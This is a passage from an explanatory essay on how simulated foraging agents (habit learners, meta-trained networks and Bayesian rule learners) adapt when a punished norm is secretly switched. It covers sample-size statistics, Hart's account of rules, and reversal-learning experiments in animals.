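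Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss in the ant by penalising large weights and continually resetting a few little-used neurons. But in a group that complies well, the neurons that detect offenders may also be little used. Resetting them could erase part of the old rule and so reduce perseveration artificially. The experimenter should therefore run the switch with and without the resets.

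### How many populations are needed

Each population counts as one data point. The 12 agents in a berry-world population learn from one another's punishments, so if a few of them start to hit neighbours at random, the conditions in which all the others learn change. Köster and colleagues therefore compared 15 populations with 15 others, which gives the 28 degrees of freedom in their tests. Treating the 360 agents as independent would have given 358 and made chance differences look far more certain than they were.

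Under the standard correction for clustered data, 12 agents from the same population provide as much information as 12/(1 + 11ρ) independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between agents in that population. If ρ is 0.5, that is fewer than two independent agents. Copying one trained population 20 times does not help either, because the copies share all their training from before they were copied.

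Comparing small numbers of runs is known to produce false findings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events. When the runs were split into two sets of five, the sets appeared to differ significantly (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer obtained p = 0.031 from five runs each of two algorithms whose true performance was the same. They recommend Welch's t-test when the two groups may vary by different amounts, as switched and unswitched populations probably would.

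No fixed number suits every experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises a pilot of about ten runs to estimate the standard deviation s, and a decision about the smallest difference Δ worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5 per cent level, the standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × (s/Δ)²

when each population supplies both values, as it does for the lead of punishment over compliance. If the pilot gives a standard deviation of 12 million steps and a lead of 8 million would be worth knowing about, the experimenter needs 18 populations, and one or two more because s is itself an estimate. Comparing separate groups, such as switched populations and beginners, takes twice as many in each group, or about 36. Fifteen per group, as in the berry experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, and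 five per group only differences of about two.

Some populations may never reach the criterion. Leaving them out would make redirection look faster than it is, so the experimenter should report how many failed and use the median time, which can still be calculated as long as more than half succeed.

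## How a habit learner, a trained fast learner and a rule learner each make the switch

A habit learner stores a separate response to each cue and changes it only through new rewards and punishments. A meta-trained network adapts to a new rule by using what it learned from practising on many changing tasks. It does this through its internal activity, while its weights stay the same. A rule learner keeps a list of possible rules and works out the new one by estimating, from what it observes, how likely each is.

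Suppose each learner is a punisher in a group of foragers that take on the colour of the last berry they ate. Red berries are banned at first. The experimenter then secretly bans green berries and allows red ones. As in the berry world, a punisher gains 15 points for hitting an offender and loses 20 for hitting anyone else. Half of the other foragers are scripted to always eat red and half to always eat green, so the punisher meets both colours equally often.

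### The habit learner

The habit learner stores one number per colour, V, which is the payoff it expects from hitting an agent of that colour. After a hit that brings payoff r, it updates the number:

V ← V + a(r − V)

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far V moves towards the latest payoff. Not firing has a payoff of 0, so the learner fires when V is positive. After long training under the old rule, V is 15 for red agents and −20 for green ones.

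After the switch, every hit on a red agent brings −20. Each update closes a fraction a of the remaining gap, so after n hits

V(red) = −20 + 35(1 − a)ⁿ

which is negative once (1 − a)ⁿ falls below 20/35, or 0.571. With a = 0.1, 0.9⁵ is 0.590 and 0.9⁶ is 0.531, so the learner needs 6 hits to stop valuing the old punishment. Hits on green agents now bring 15, so

V(green) = 15 − 35(1 − a)ⁿ

which is positive once (1 − a)ⁿ falls below 15/35, or 0.429. Since 0.9⁸ is 0.430 and 0.9⁹ is 0.387, the learner needs 9 hits to value the new punishment. With a = 0.5, it needs only 1 and 2.

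The 6 hits on red agents take only 6 encounters, but the learner hits green agents only by accident. If that happens in one of every 100 encounters with green agents, 9 hits take about 900 encounters. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 reduces the 900 encounters to about 200, still far more than the single encounter the learner then needs to stop hitting red agents.

A high learning rate also makes the learner easy to mislead. Suppose the rule has not changed, but the learner aims at a red agent and accidentally hits an innocent one, losing 20 points. With a = 0.1, V(red) drops from 15 to 11.5 and the learner keeps punishing red agents. With a = 0.5, V(red) drops to −2.5 and the learner stops.

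Nothing the habit learner finds out about red agents affects what it does to green ones, and neither affects what it eats.

### A network that has practised changing

Meta-learning adds a second, faster kind of learning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. Each network received the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed that action. Every episode presented a new task from the same family and started with a cleared hidden state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total reward across episodes.

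No fixed way of acting does well on all the tasks in such a family. The network therefore earns the most reward with weights that let it record in its hidden state what has worked in the current episode and use that record to choose its next action. After training, the experimenter can freeze the weights, and the network still improves at each new task as its hidden state changes.

In the foraging world, the banned berry would vary between training episodes, and in some episodes the ban would change halfway. If a trained punisher hit a red agent and lost 20 points, it would receive that loss as an input at the next step. This input would change the network's hidden state, and therefore how it responded to the next red agent it met.

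The idea of "learning to learn" is much older than these networks. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) notes that researchers often credit it to the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys. Harlow let a monkey choose between two objects, one of which always covered food, and replaced them with two new ones after a set number of trials. An experienced monkey had to guess on the first trial with each new pair, but then chose correctly every time.

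Duan and colleagues developed a recurrent meta-learner for reinforcement learning in the same year as Wang and colleagues. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that on simple tasks both designs performed nearly as well as algorithms that are optimal in the long run. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later evidence from reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice changes during the task, much as the punishable behaviour does in a rule switch. Improvement across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons in one region of the prefrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

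Wang and colleagues recreated Harlow's experiment with photographs on a simulated screen. An agent gained a point for turning its view to one of two pictures and lost a point for turning to the other. After its weights were frozen, a well-trained agent shown new photographs chose correctly from the second trial onwards, whichever picture it had picked first. But only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level with the better of two network designs, and 26 per cent with the other. So if a single trained population fails to adjust to a rule switch, the training may have gone badly.

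### What practice teaches the network

The experiment closest to a rule switch used a "restless bandit", a choice between two options whose chances of paying out change during the episode. One option paid out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. In some episodes p jumped often and in others rarely, and the network had to infer which from its own rewards alone.

Wang and colleagues compared the network with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning that updates a stored value in the same way as the habit learner. They fixed the rule's learning rate at 0.5, the value that worked best across all episodes. The network lost less reward than the rule, even with its weights frozen. When they fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the network's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in episodes with frequent jumps. The network had evidently learned to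 judge how fast conditions were changing and to adjust how fast it learned.

The network needs its latest reward as an input to do any of this. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, performance on the bandit tasks fell to chance. Köster and colleagues' foragers have a memory, but they are not meta-learners because they lack this input and their taboos never changed.

Practice can also teach a network how parts of a task are related. In another experiment, some networks were trained on pairs of options where a high chance of reward from one always meant a low chance from the other. They did better on such pairs than networks trained on options with independent chances, but worse when the chances were independent.

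A network could change its treatment of both colours after one mistake if exactly one of red and green was banned in every training episode. Losing 20 points for hitting a red agent would then also mean that green is now banned, so the network could stop punishing red agents and start punishing green ones. The habit learner would have to find out about green separately. But if the experimenter lifted the ban on red and banned nothing in its place, the same network would probably start hitting innocent green agents, because it had never trained on an episode in which both colours were allowed.

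A trained network can also learn to give up immediate reward for information. Wang and colleagues had a network make five choices per episode among 11 options. Nine options were worth 1 point and one was worth 5, and the 5-point option changed from episode to episode. The remaining option gave at most 1 point, but the exact amount showed which option was worth 5. Choosing this informative option first and the 5-point option from then on earns 20.55 points per episode on average, while trying the other ten one by one until the 5-point option turns up earns 11. The network learned to choose the informative option first, although it gives only 0.55 points on average and a random choice among the others gives 1.4.

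A punisher could learn to fire test shots for the same reason. Let p be the probability that green is now banned, and N the number of encounters with green agents still to come in the episode. If there are no further switches, firing one test shot and acting on the result gains 15pN − 20(1 − p) on average, compared with never hitting a green agent. This is positive when

p > 20/(15N + 20)

With one encounter left, the threshold is 4/7, the same as for any single shot in the berry world. With 100 left, it is about 1.3 per cent. A network trained on enough switches could therefore benefit from checking green agents now and then, instead of waiting for an accident as the habit learner does.

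### Recent work on learning with frozen weights

Researchers now often call this ability in-context reinforcement learning. According to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), recent studies have more often used transformers, which take a stored sequence of observations, actions and rewards as input instead of condensing it into a hidden state. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) trained a transformer to act in new tasks using a record of another agent's exploration. A punisher with a similar record of every agent's shots could learn that hitting a green agent was now rewarded without hitting one itself.

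It is less clear how such networks do this. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common hypothesis that a trained network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm, which may be unknown, each time it computes an action from its inputs. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the only plausible explanation, but adds that it is hard to explain why the algorithm develops, because researchers would need to understand both the network's internals and the training process. Researchers cannot yet assume that a network that adapts quickly contains anything like a statement of the rule.

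In *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026), a slower part of the network detects changes in the hidden context from the history of the network's actions and rewards, and it keeps its hidden state from one block of trials to the next. The study describes this as a fixed policy responding to its inputs and avoids saying that the network adapts. The description is accurate because the weights don't change, but it would apply equally to any frozen network that passed a rule-switch test.

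Practice with one kind of change may not prepare a network for another. *METTA* (2026) tested meta-trained agents on families of simulated robot tasks that were absent from training. A new memory design raised success rates on those tasks by up to about 40 per cent over the alternatives and generalised much better than the recurrent method of Duan and colleagues. A recurrent network trained on changing colour bans might therefore do badly when the experimenter bans a place instead, although a better memory design could help.

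### A learner that infers rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn explicit rules. The agents live in a world of apple orchards, private territories and a river that needs cleaning. They use Bayesian rule induction, giving each of 68 candidate rules a starting probability of 0.05 and revising it as evidence comes in. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain result, such as stepping onto someone else's land where an apple grows. An obligation has a condition, a goal and a deadline. For example, an agent with the role of cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps if it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

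A learning agent assumes that other agents pursue their own interests but all obey the same rules. For each candidate rule, it plans what another agent would do if that rule were in force, assigning higher probabilities to actions with higher planned value. It compares these predictions with what the agent actually did. If a hungry agent walks around an apple on a neighbour's land, that is likely if a rule forbids taking such apples and unlikely otherwise, so the rule becomes more probable. In some of the experiments, an agent obeys a rule once the rule's probability reaches 0.95. When planning its own actions, the agent subtracts 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a prohibition it believes in.

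For a rule's probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, its odds must rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. If each observation is nine times as likely with the rule as without it, three observations are enough, because they multiply the odds by 9³, or 729.

In the first experiment, a learner picked up most of five rules by watching three experienced agents follow them for 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner the list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of the world, so it had much less to discover than Köster and colleagues' foragers. The rule that farmers must pay the cleaner reached an average probability of only 0.4, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the learner took as evidence against the rule.

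The learner also adopted rules that nobody followed. By the end it had adopted 83 per cent of the five real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had adopted were real. For example, it learned a rule against moving when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Some candidate rules overlapped, and the learner revised each one separately, so evidence for one could raise its confidence in several others. After a rule switch, such a learner might keep obeying a rule that had never existed. An experimenter would need to record its beliefs before the switch to avoid counting this as perseveration.

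In a second experiment, groups that followed the five rules earned more and kept more of their orchards alive than groups that followed none. A third experiment replaced agents with newcomers that had to learn the rules by watching. A ban on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group gradually forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. An old rule can therefore disappear without a rule switch when a population keeps changing. In the last experiment, three learners with no rules to copy tried out possible rules and watched one another. They converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose.

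None of these experiments involved punishment. The agents learned the rules from what others did or avoided, and they obeyed because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had designed them to want to. After a hidden switch, such an agent could notice that others had begun to eat red berries and avoid green ones, and revise its beliefs about the rules without punishing anyone. However, none of the experiments changed the rules partway through, and the method for updating beliefs does not allow for the possibility that a rule has ended.

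### How expecting change affects a rule learner

A calculation with two possible rules shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a learner knows that either red or green is banned and starts by treating the two as equally likely. Each event it sees is nine times as likely under one rule as under the other, as would happen if 90 per cent of the punishments it saw fell on real offenders and 10 per cent on innocent agents. It first sees 20 events that favour the red ban and then, after the switch, only events that favour the green ban.

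A learner that assumes rules never change multiplies the odds in favour of the red ban by 9 after each supporting event. After 20 supporting events, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1. Each contrary event divides the odds by 9, so the learner needs 20 contrary events to get back to even odds. If it had seen 100 supporting events, it would need 100 contrary ones.

Another learner expects the rule to change with probability 0.01 before each event. If it gives the red ban probability q after one event, then just before the next one it gives it

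q′ = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

The learner then converts q′ into odds, q′/(1 − q′), and multiplies or divides them by 9. After 20 supporting events, q has settled at about 0.9987, and it can't go higher because the learner always allows for a recent change.

Just before the first contrary event, q′ is 0.9888, or odds of about 88 to 1. Dividing by 9 gives 9.78 to 1, or a probability of 0.907. Before the second contrary event, q′ is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.907, or 0.899, with odds of about 8.91 to 1. Dividing by 9 again gives 0.99 to 1, so after two contrary events the learner's belief in the old rule is 0.497, just below one half.

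| Contrary events since the switch | Probability of the red ban, if rules never change | Probability of the red ban, if change has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | almost 1 | 0.907 |
| 2 | almost 1 | 0.497 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0.099 |
| 19 | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 21 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

A shot is worthwhile only above the 4/7 threshold, so the learner that expects change stops punishing red agents after two contrary events and starts punishing green ones after three. The learner that expects no change stops punishing red agents after 20 and starts punishing green ones after 21.

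Expecting change makes the learner easier to mislead while the rule stays the same. In this example, one in ten events is misleading, and two misleading events in a row make the learner doubt a rule that is still in force. This happens about once every 110 events, although the next normal event restores its belief in the rule to about 0.9. If the learner expects changes with a probability of only 0.001, it takes four contrary events instead of two to make it doubt the rule, so it is misled less often.

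### Why speed alone does not identify the learner

The table below compares the learners. The figures for the meta-trained network are predictions that assume it has learned the ideal response to a world where exactly one of the two colours is banned.

| Learner | Stops punishing red agents after | Starts punishing green agents after |
|---|---|---|
| Habit learner, a = 0.1 | 6 hits on red agents | 9 hits on green agents |
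| Habit learner, a = 0.5 | 1 hit on a red agent | 2 hits on green agents |
| Meta-trained network | 1 hit on an agent of either colour | the same hit |
| Rule learner that expects no change | 20 observed events | 21 observed events |
| Rule learner that expects change | 2 observed events | 3 observed events |

The slowest learner in the table represents the rule explicitly, and the habit learner with a high learning rate needs fewer experiences than either rule learner. Different numbers would change the order. A rule learner that received the berry world's payoffs directly and knew they were reliable would need only one hit, because that payoff is impossible under the old rule. Hits and observed events are also different kinds of experience, and a group may supply far more of one than the other.

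The learning rate and the expected frequency of change both determine how quickly a learner discounts past experience, and Wang and colleagues' network learned to adjust this speed itself. A fast switch therefore mainly shows that the learner gives recent experience a lot of weight, whatever form its knowledge takes. A slow switch can result from a low learning rate, a firm belief that rules don't change, little practice with change, or the loss of plasticity that long training can cause.

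More elaborate behavioural signs can also mislead. Neuroscientists use a two-step task to distinguish planning from habit. One first choice leads to room A three-quarters of the time and otherwise to room B, while the other choice does the reverse. Suppose an agent makes the choice that usually leads to B, ends up in A by chance and finds a reward there. A habit learner tends to repeat that choice because a reward followed it. An agent that plans makes the other choice because it is more likely to lead back to A. Wang and colleagues' network behaved like a planner, although the algorithm that trained its weights does no planning. They caution that this pattern of choices could have other explanations.

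Experiments can tell the learners apart only in situations where they would do different things, not just the same thing at different speeds. For instance, what the habit learner learns about whom to hit gives it no reason to change what it eats.

### "Red is banned" and "whatever the altar shows is banned"

Even an agent that represents a rule may be slow to switch if it represents the wrong one. For example, an altar in the foraging world might display the banned berry. "Red is banned" is a first-order rule, which names the forbidden behaviour directly. "Whatever the altar shows is banned" is a second-order rule, which specifies where to find the first-order rule. Both rules require the same behaviour as long as the altar is red. When it turns green, an agent that believes only that red is banned has to gather new evidence, while one that follows the altar only has to look at it.

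The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a similar contrast to show why habits cannot explain law. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he imagines a country whose people have obeyed King Rex for many years. Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, issues his first order. If law rests only on the habit of obeying a particular person, this order is not yet law, and the country has no lawmaker until people form a habit of obeying Rex II.

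Legal systems normally have no such gap. Rex II's first order can be law even if he dies immediately after giving it. Hart concludes that people must already have accepted a more general rule during Rex I's reign, such as one giving the eldest descendant in a certain line the right to make law. Such a rule covers future lawgivers as well as the present one, whereas a habit of obeying Rex I concerns only him.

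Hart argues that a habit cannot give a successor the right to rule, and that a habit of obeying the father does not make it likely that people will obey the son. The point about likelihood carries over easily to artificial agents, because agents that have only ever seen a red altar, like those in *Altared Environments*, may not follow it when it turns green. The point about rights has no clear counterpart among agents that avoid berries to save points.

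A Bayesian learner has the same difficulty under a fixed altar. Each event has the same probability under "red is banned" as under the second-order rule, "whatever the altar shows is banned", so the evidence never changes the odds between them. A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the simpler rule still has those odds after 1,000 events with a red altar. If the altar turns green and the group starts to punish green agents, each clear event favours the second-order rule by a factor of 9, and after three events the learner prefers it by about 7 to 1. It can then respond to the next change of altar immediately.

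One might reply to Hart that people had a habit of obeying whoever was king, and that Rex I and Rex II both happened to be king. *Austin on sovereignty*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, considers this reply and gives Hart's likely answer. Suppose Rex II's brother Bruce also claims the throne. People then need a way to decide which of them is king, such as choosing the oldest surviving child, and that is already a rule.

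The reply is stronger for artificial agents. With three possible altar colours and three possible target colours, a habit learner could store a separate value for each of the nine combinations and fire in the three where the colours match. After enough training, it would respond at once to a change in altar colour without having learned a general rule. It would fail only with a colour it had not met in training, because it would have no stored value for that colour. An agent that had learned to compare the two colours could also handle a new one. An immediate response to a familiar altar colour therefore does not by itself show that an agent has learned the second-order rule.

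In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, another chapter of the same book, Hart calls the accepted test for identifying a society's laws its rule of recognition. In Rex's simple kingdom, the only test is whether Rex enacted the law. A group of agents with two altars would also need a test. Sarkar and colleagues describe an agent that works out which institution its community follows. They give self-interested agents a reason to follow the same one, because an agent gains nothing by punishing according to one institution if everyone else punishes according to another. That reason disappears if the group stops enforcing what the institution announces.

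These agents also lack attitudes that Hart expects of people who follow a rule. In his account, where there is a rule, people generally regard criticism of offenders as justified, and at least some see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. The foragers punish offenders to earn 15 points, and nothing in their design corresponds to a view that the punishment is deserved.

Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, says Hart is usually read as claiming that rules consist of social practices or follow from them. Critics object that some practices are not rules, such as people's general habit of standing back from the kerb before crossing a busy road. Adams argues that in the passages at issue Hart was only distinguishing a group that acts on a regularity from one that follows a rule, not offering a theory of rules, and that his remarks are good enough for that purpose.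 The comparison with artificial agents needs only this distinction.

In one of Hart's examples, a chess player moves the queen in a certain way and also has views about how everyone else should move it. The same standard guides the player's own moves and the player's criticism of others, and a rule switch is meant to detect this connection. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list of candidate rules ends with one that could make the connection in an artificial agent: if another agent has violated a norm, sanction it. Because this rule names no particular behaviour, an agent that believed it and then learned that green was banned could avoid green berries and punish those who ate them, without learning the second response separately. The experiments included no sanctions, so they did not test whether an agent would do this.

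## Tests that separate a represented rule from fast relearning

In 1988, the psychologist William Vaughan reported that pigeons could apparently reverse a whole category after seeing only a few of its members. He divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20 and rewarded the birds for pecking at only one set. Once they had learned which slides brought food, he swapped which set was rewarded, and he repeated this many times. Eventually, according to Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues (2002), in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, the birds needed to see only a few slides after a swap before they responded correctly to the rest.

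Foragers that switched in this way would stop punishing agents of every formerly banned colour after finding that one of those colours was now allowed. They would seem to have a represented rule. But Vaughan's birds might have learned 40 separate responses and then, through long practice, learned to reverse all of them after an unexpected result.

### Why reversing everything is not enough

If the birds had only learned to flip familiar responses, they would reverse quickly only with slides they had already reversed many times. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task*, tested this idea with two monkeys. Each picture signalled either orange juice, which the monkey should lick, or salty water, which it should not. A set had four pictures of each kind, and the experimenters reversed the outcomes of all eight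 without warning.

The monkeys took more than 200 sessions to become fast at reversals. By then, they still always made an error on the first trial after a reversal, when they unexpectedly got salt. But in 87 per cent of sessions for one monkey and 91 per cent for the other, they then responded correctly to all seven remaining pictures. They were almost as quick with pictures they had first seen that day and had never reversed before. With sets of 10 to 20 new pictures, the monkeys took longer to learn the original outcomes, but set size had no detectable effect on how well they reversed.

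These results count against a trick that works only with familiar pictures. But a monkey could have learned a general trick of doing the opposite with every picture after a surprise, which would work as well with 20 new pictures as with eight old ones. Hosokawa and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys could in theory have flipped each association individually, but they think this unlikely because it would get harder as the number of pictures grew.

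Hosokawa and colleagues also varied when they reversed a new set. When they reversed it as soon as the monkeys had got all eight pictures right once, the monkeys needed about four passes through the set to recover. When they reversed it after four extra passes under the original outcomes, the monkeys needed only two. The researchers conclude that the monkeys learned the pictures individually and grouped them a little later. But a monkey that flipped individual responses might show the same pattern, because some of its early correct responses would have been lucky guesses, and flipping a guess doesn't help.

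Jitsumori and colleagues found that fast reversal and grouping don't always occur together. They trained four pigeons to choose between patterns of lights from two sets, each containing patterns A, B, C and D. They repeatedly reversed the A and B patterns together in one phase, and the C and D patterns together in another. They then rewarded choices between the two A patterns and occasionally inserted an unrewarded choice between the two B patterns.

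Each test had two sessions with opposite rewards for the A patterns. A bird that used its latest experience with the A patterns to choose between the B patterns would be right almost every time in both sessions. A bird that stuck to whichever B pattern had last brought food would be right in one session and wrong in the other, so it would average about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Two of the four birds became good at reversing. Both passed the test for A and B, and for A and D, a pair they had never reversed together. But neither passed the test for C and D in both directions, although they had averaged 79 and 83 per cent correct on the first block of trials after recent reversals of that pair. A forager that switches quickly between two familiar rules might likewise lack a category that joins the banned colours.

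### The first encounter after an announced change

The experimenter can change the altar and the payoffs from red to green, let the agent read the altar, and record how it responds to its first green berry and its first green neighbour. Only the first encounter in each role counts, because the payoff from any act gives the agent new evidence. The experimenter can get many first encounters by copying the agent and giving each copy a single encounter.

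In its first response after the altar changes, a habit learner with one value per colour will follow the old rule. A meta-trained network should follow the new rule if its training included altars that changed, and so should a rule learner that represents what is banned as depending on the altar. A correct first response therefore shows that the agent did not need a reward or punishment to switch, but the agent could still have stored a response to each combination of altar and berry colour.

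A correct response also doesn't show that the old habit has gone. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise matching symbols to responses for four days and then changed the pairings. Participants learned the new pairings easily, but they often gave the old response when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a symbol appeared. Hardwick and colleagues explain that the symbol still prepared the old response, which the new one replaced if there was time.

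A simulated forager usually does the same amount of computation at every step, so the experimenter cannot put it under time pressure. But with a recurrent network, the experimenter could vary how many steps pass between reading the altar and meeting a green agent. If the network followed the old rule after one step and the new rule after five, it would still have the old response, and the new information would take time to override it.

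### Switching the rule with frozen weights

If the weights are frozen, a habit learner that stores its values in them cannot adapt to a hidden rule switch. A meta-trained network that receives its latest reward can adapt, as Wang and colleagues' network did when the odds changed, and so can a rule learner whose beliefs are separate from its weights. But adapting does not show whether the network's hidden state stores one entry for the whole category or a separate one for each colour.

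If the weights are not frozen, the experimenter can clear the hidden state after the switch. A network that adapted only through its activity should then return to the behaviour it starts each episode with, while one that relearned through its weights should keep following the new rule.

Relearning can also leave traces of the old training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of each agent on eight different goals, producing 96 retrained agents. They placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair of objects.

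The agents still preferred features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the response to it, and the agents learned less about the new feature. An agent could therefore perform well on its second goal while keeping preferences from its first.

After foragers have relearned which berries are banned, an experimenter could offer them a choice between berries that neither rule covers. Their choice may reveal an aversion left over from the old rule, which would suggest that they relearned through changes to their weights. Finding no aversion would be weaker evidence that they didn't, since extra training might have removed it.

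### Altar colours that never appeared in training

Showing a colour on the altar for the first time distinguishes an agent that compares colours from one that has memorised combinations. Suppose the world has 12 colours and the altar shows the one that is banned. During training, the agents see all 12 colours on berries and neighbours but only nine on the altar. The experimenter then freezes the weights and shows the other three on the altar.

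An agent that memorises combinations has learned 108 of them, from nine altar colours and 12 neighbour colours, and has nothing stored for the 36 that involve the three new altar colours. A rule learner that believes the altar is decisive fires only at neighbours whose colour matches it. An agent that picked one neighbour colour at random for each new altar would get all three right with a probability of 1 in 1,728. A meta-trained network might pass or fail, depending on whether nine colours had been enough for it to learn to compare the altar's colour with the neighbour's.

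Consistent behaviour is not enough to show that an agent represents a rule. Brown and Young also tested a colour and two shapes that had not appeared in any agent's training. They scored how strongly each object attracted an agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of pairs not used for the scoring. This consistency, which training had not required, came from the agents' responses to the objects' features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and training on one feature sometimes changed the response to another.

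A forager that sees its first purple altar might therefore treat it as blue. The experimenter can check by offering it a purple neighbour and a blue one. A forager that compares colours will fire at the purple neighbour, while one that relies on resemblance to familiar altars may fire at the blue neighbour.

*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* also makes the two explanations predict opposite choices. Pigeons first learned to give one response to two stimuli shown separately and the opposite response when they were shown together. They then saw new combinations of familiar parts. A bird that relied on the parts would give the response both parts had required, and a bird that had learned the rule would give the opposite. Adult humans followed the rule in this kind of task, while pigeons and rats relied on the parts.

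Pigeons can do better with relations between stimuli after different training. Goodman (2011) repeatedly reversed a task in which four experienced pigeons judged whether two items were the same or different, and the birds then transferred to new items. Comparing an altar's colour with a neighbour's also means judging sameness, so success with a new altar need not require an understanding of authority.

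### Changing only some members

In a partial switch, the experimenter changes a few members of a banned category and tests the agent on members for which it has seen no change. The logic goes back to experiments reviewed in *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving* (Kendler and Kendler, 1962). For example, an experimenter shows a learner four cards that differ in size and colour, and first rewards the learner for choosing large cards. The experimenter then rewards either small cards, which is a reversal, or black cards, which is a shift to a new dimension.

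| Card | Rewarded at first | Rewarded after a reversal | Rewarded after a shift to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large white | Yes | No | No |
| Small black | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small white | No | Yes | No |

A learner that stores a separate response to each card has to change all four responses after a reversal but only two after a shift to colour, so it should find the reversal harder. A learner that first identifies the size and then responds to it should find the reversal easier, because it can keep attending to size and change only its response. After a shift to colour, it has to attend to colour instead. Adult humans generally found the reversal easier, while animals and young children found the shift to a new dimension easier.

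Age in adulthood may matter too. *Optional shift behavior in children and young and elderly adults* describes a 1964 study by Crovitz in which 10 of 26 older men learned a reversal, compared with 28 of 32 young adults. Crovitz suggested that the older men, like young children, might lack the intermediate step, but they could have failed to learn the reversal for other reasons.

The number of features also affects the comparison between reversals and shifts. Kenoyer (1967), in *Some Experimental Parameters Affecting Mediation in Concept Learning*, assumed that a learner can use both methods at once and that difficulty depends on how many associations each method has to change. With three two-valued features instead of two, there are eight cards, so a learner that stores each card separately has to change eight responses after a reversal and four after a shift. A difference in speed may therefore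 reflect the number of cards as well as the kind of learner.

Medin got more information from the shift to a new dimension by looking separately at the cards whose rewards had changed and the cards whose rewards had not. In the table, the large black and small white cards keep their old rewards after the shift to colour. A learner that has dropped the old rule may make mistakes on these cards, but one that learned a separate response to each card has no reason to, so errors on unchanged cards can be a sign of a rule.

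The evidence from pigeons is mixed. Bhatt and Wasserman (1989), in *Secondary generalization and categorization in pigeons*, trained birds to classify 48 pictures, then taught them new responses to four of the pictures and tested them on the other 44. The birds' choices fitted the original training better than the new training. But in *Non-Similarity-Based Conceptualization in Pigeons via Secondary or Mediated Generalization*, pigeons learned to give the same response to two classes that look different, such as cars and chairs. After learning a new response to one class, they gave it to the other class as well.

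*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a similar transfer. Pigeons learned that a red light and a vertical line both called for choosing a circle. After the birds learned to choose a blue light when they saw red, they also tended to choose the blue light when they saw the vertical line. Bhatt and Wasserman's results may have differed because they changed only four of 48 pictures, which a bird could treat as exceptions.

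Researchers have also tested this kind of transfer in software. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a 2026 review, covers experiments on whether a reasoning system called NARS would extend a newly learned response from one stimulus to another with the same consequences. According to the review, such transfer is weaker than full equivalence, which also requires, for example, that a link learned in one direction works in reverse.

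### From punisher to eater

Transfer between roles is the most direct test of the connection in the definition of a represented rule. The experimenter removes all berries, so the agent experiences the rule switch only as a punisher. It learns that hitting a green neighbour now earns points and hitting a red one loses them. Then the experimenter freezes the agent's weights, removes the neighbours and offers it a green berry.

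The habit learner eats the berry, because it learns the two roles separately. A rule learner avoids it if the same belief governs both roles. The meta-trained network's response depends on its training. If the same colours were banned for eaters and punishable for punishers in every training episode, evidence from one role would predict which actions were rewarded in the other, and the network could learn to use it. If the banned and punishable colours changed independently, training would not reward using that evidence.

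The pigeons' transfer from red lights to vertical lines is encouraging, but it does not show transfer between roles, because the birds only applied a new response to another stimulus. No experiment appears to have tested artificial agents for transfer from punishing to complying after a rule switch. Such a test would also need a control berry that is never banned.

Transfer from complying to punishing should be tested separately. An agent that experiences the rule switch only as an eater learns that eating green now leads to punishment, but not that it would gain by punishing others. Transfer could succeed from punishing to complying but fail in the other direction, and averaging the two results would hide the difference.

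### A partial-switch experiment with 12 colours

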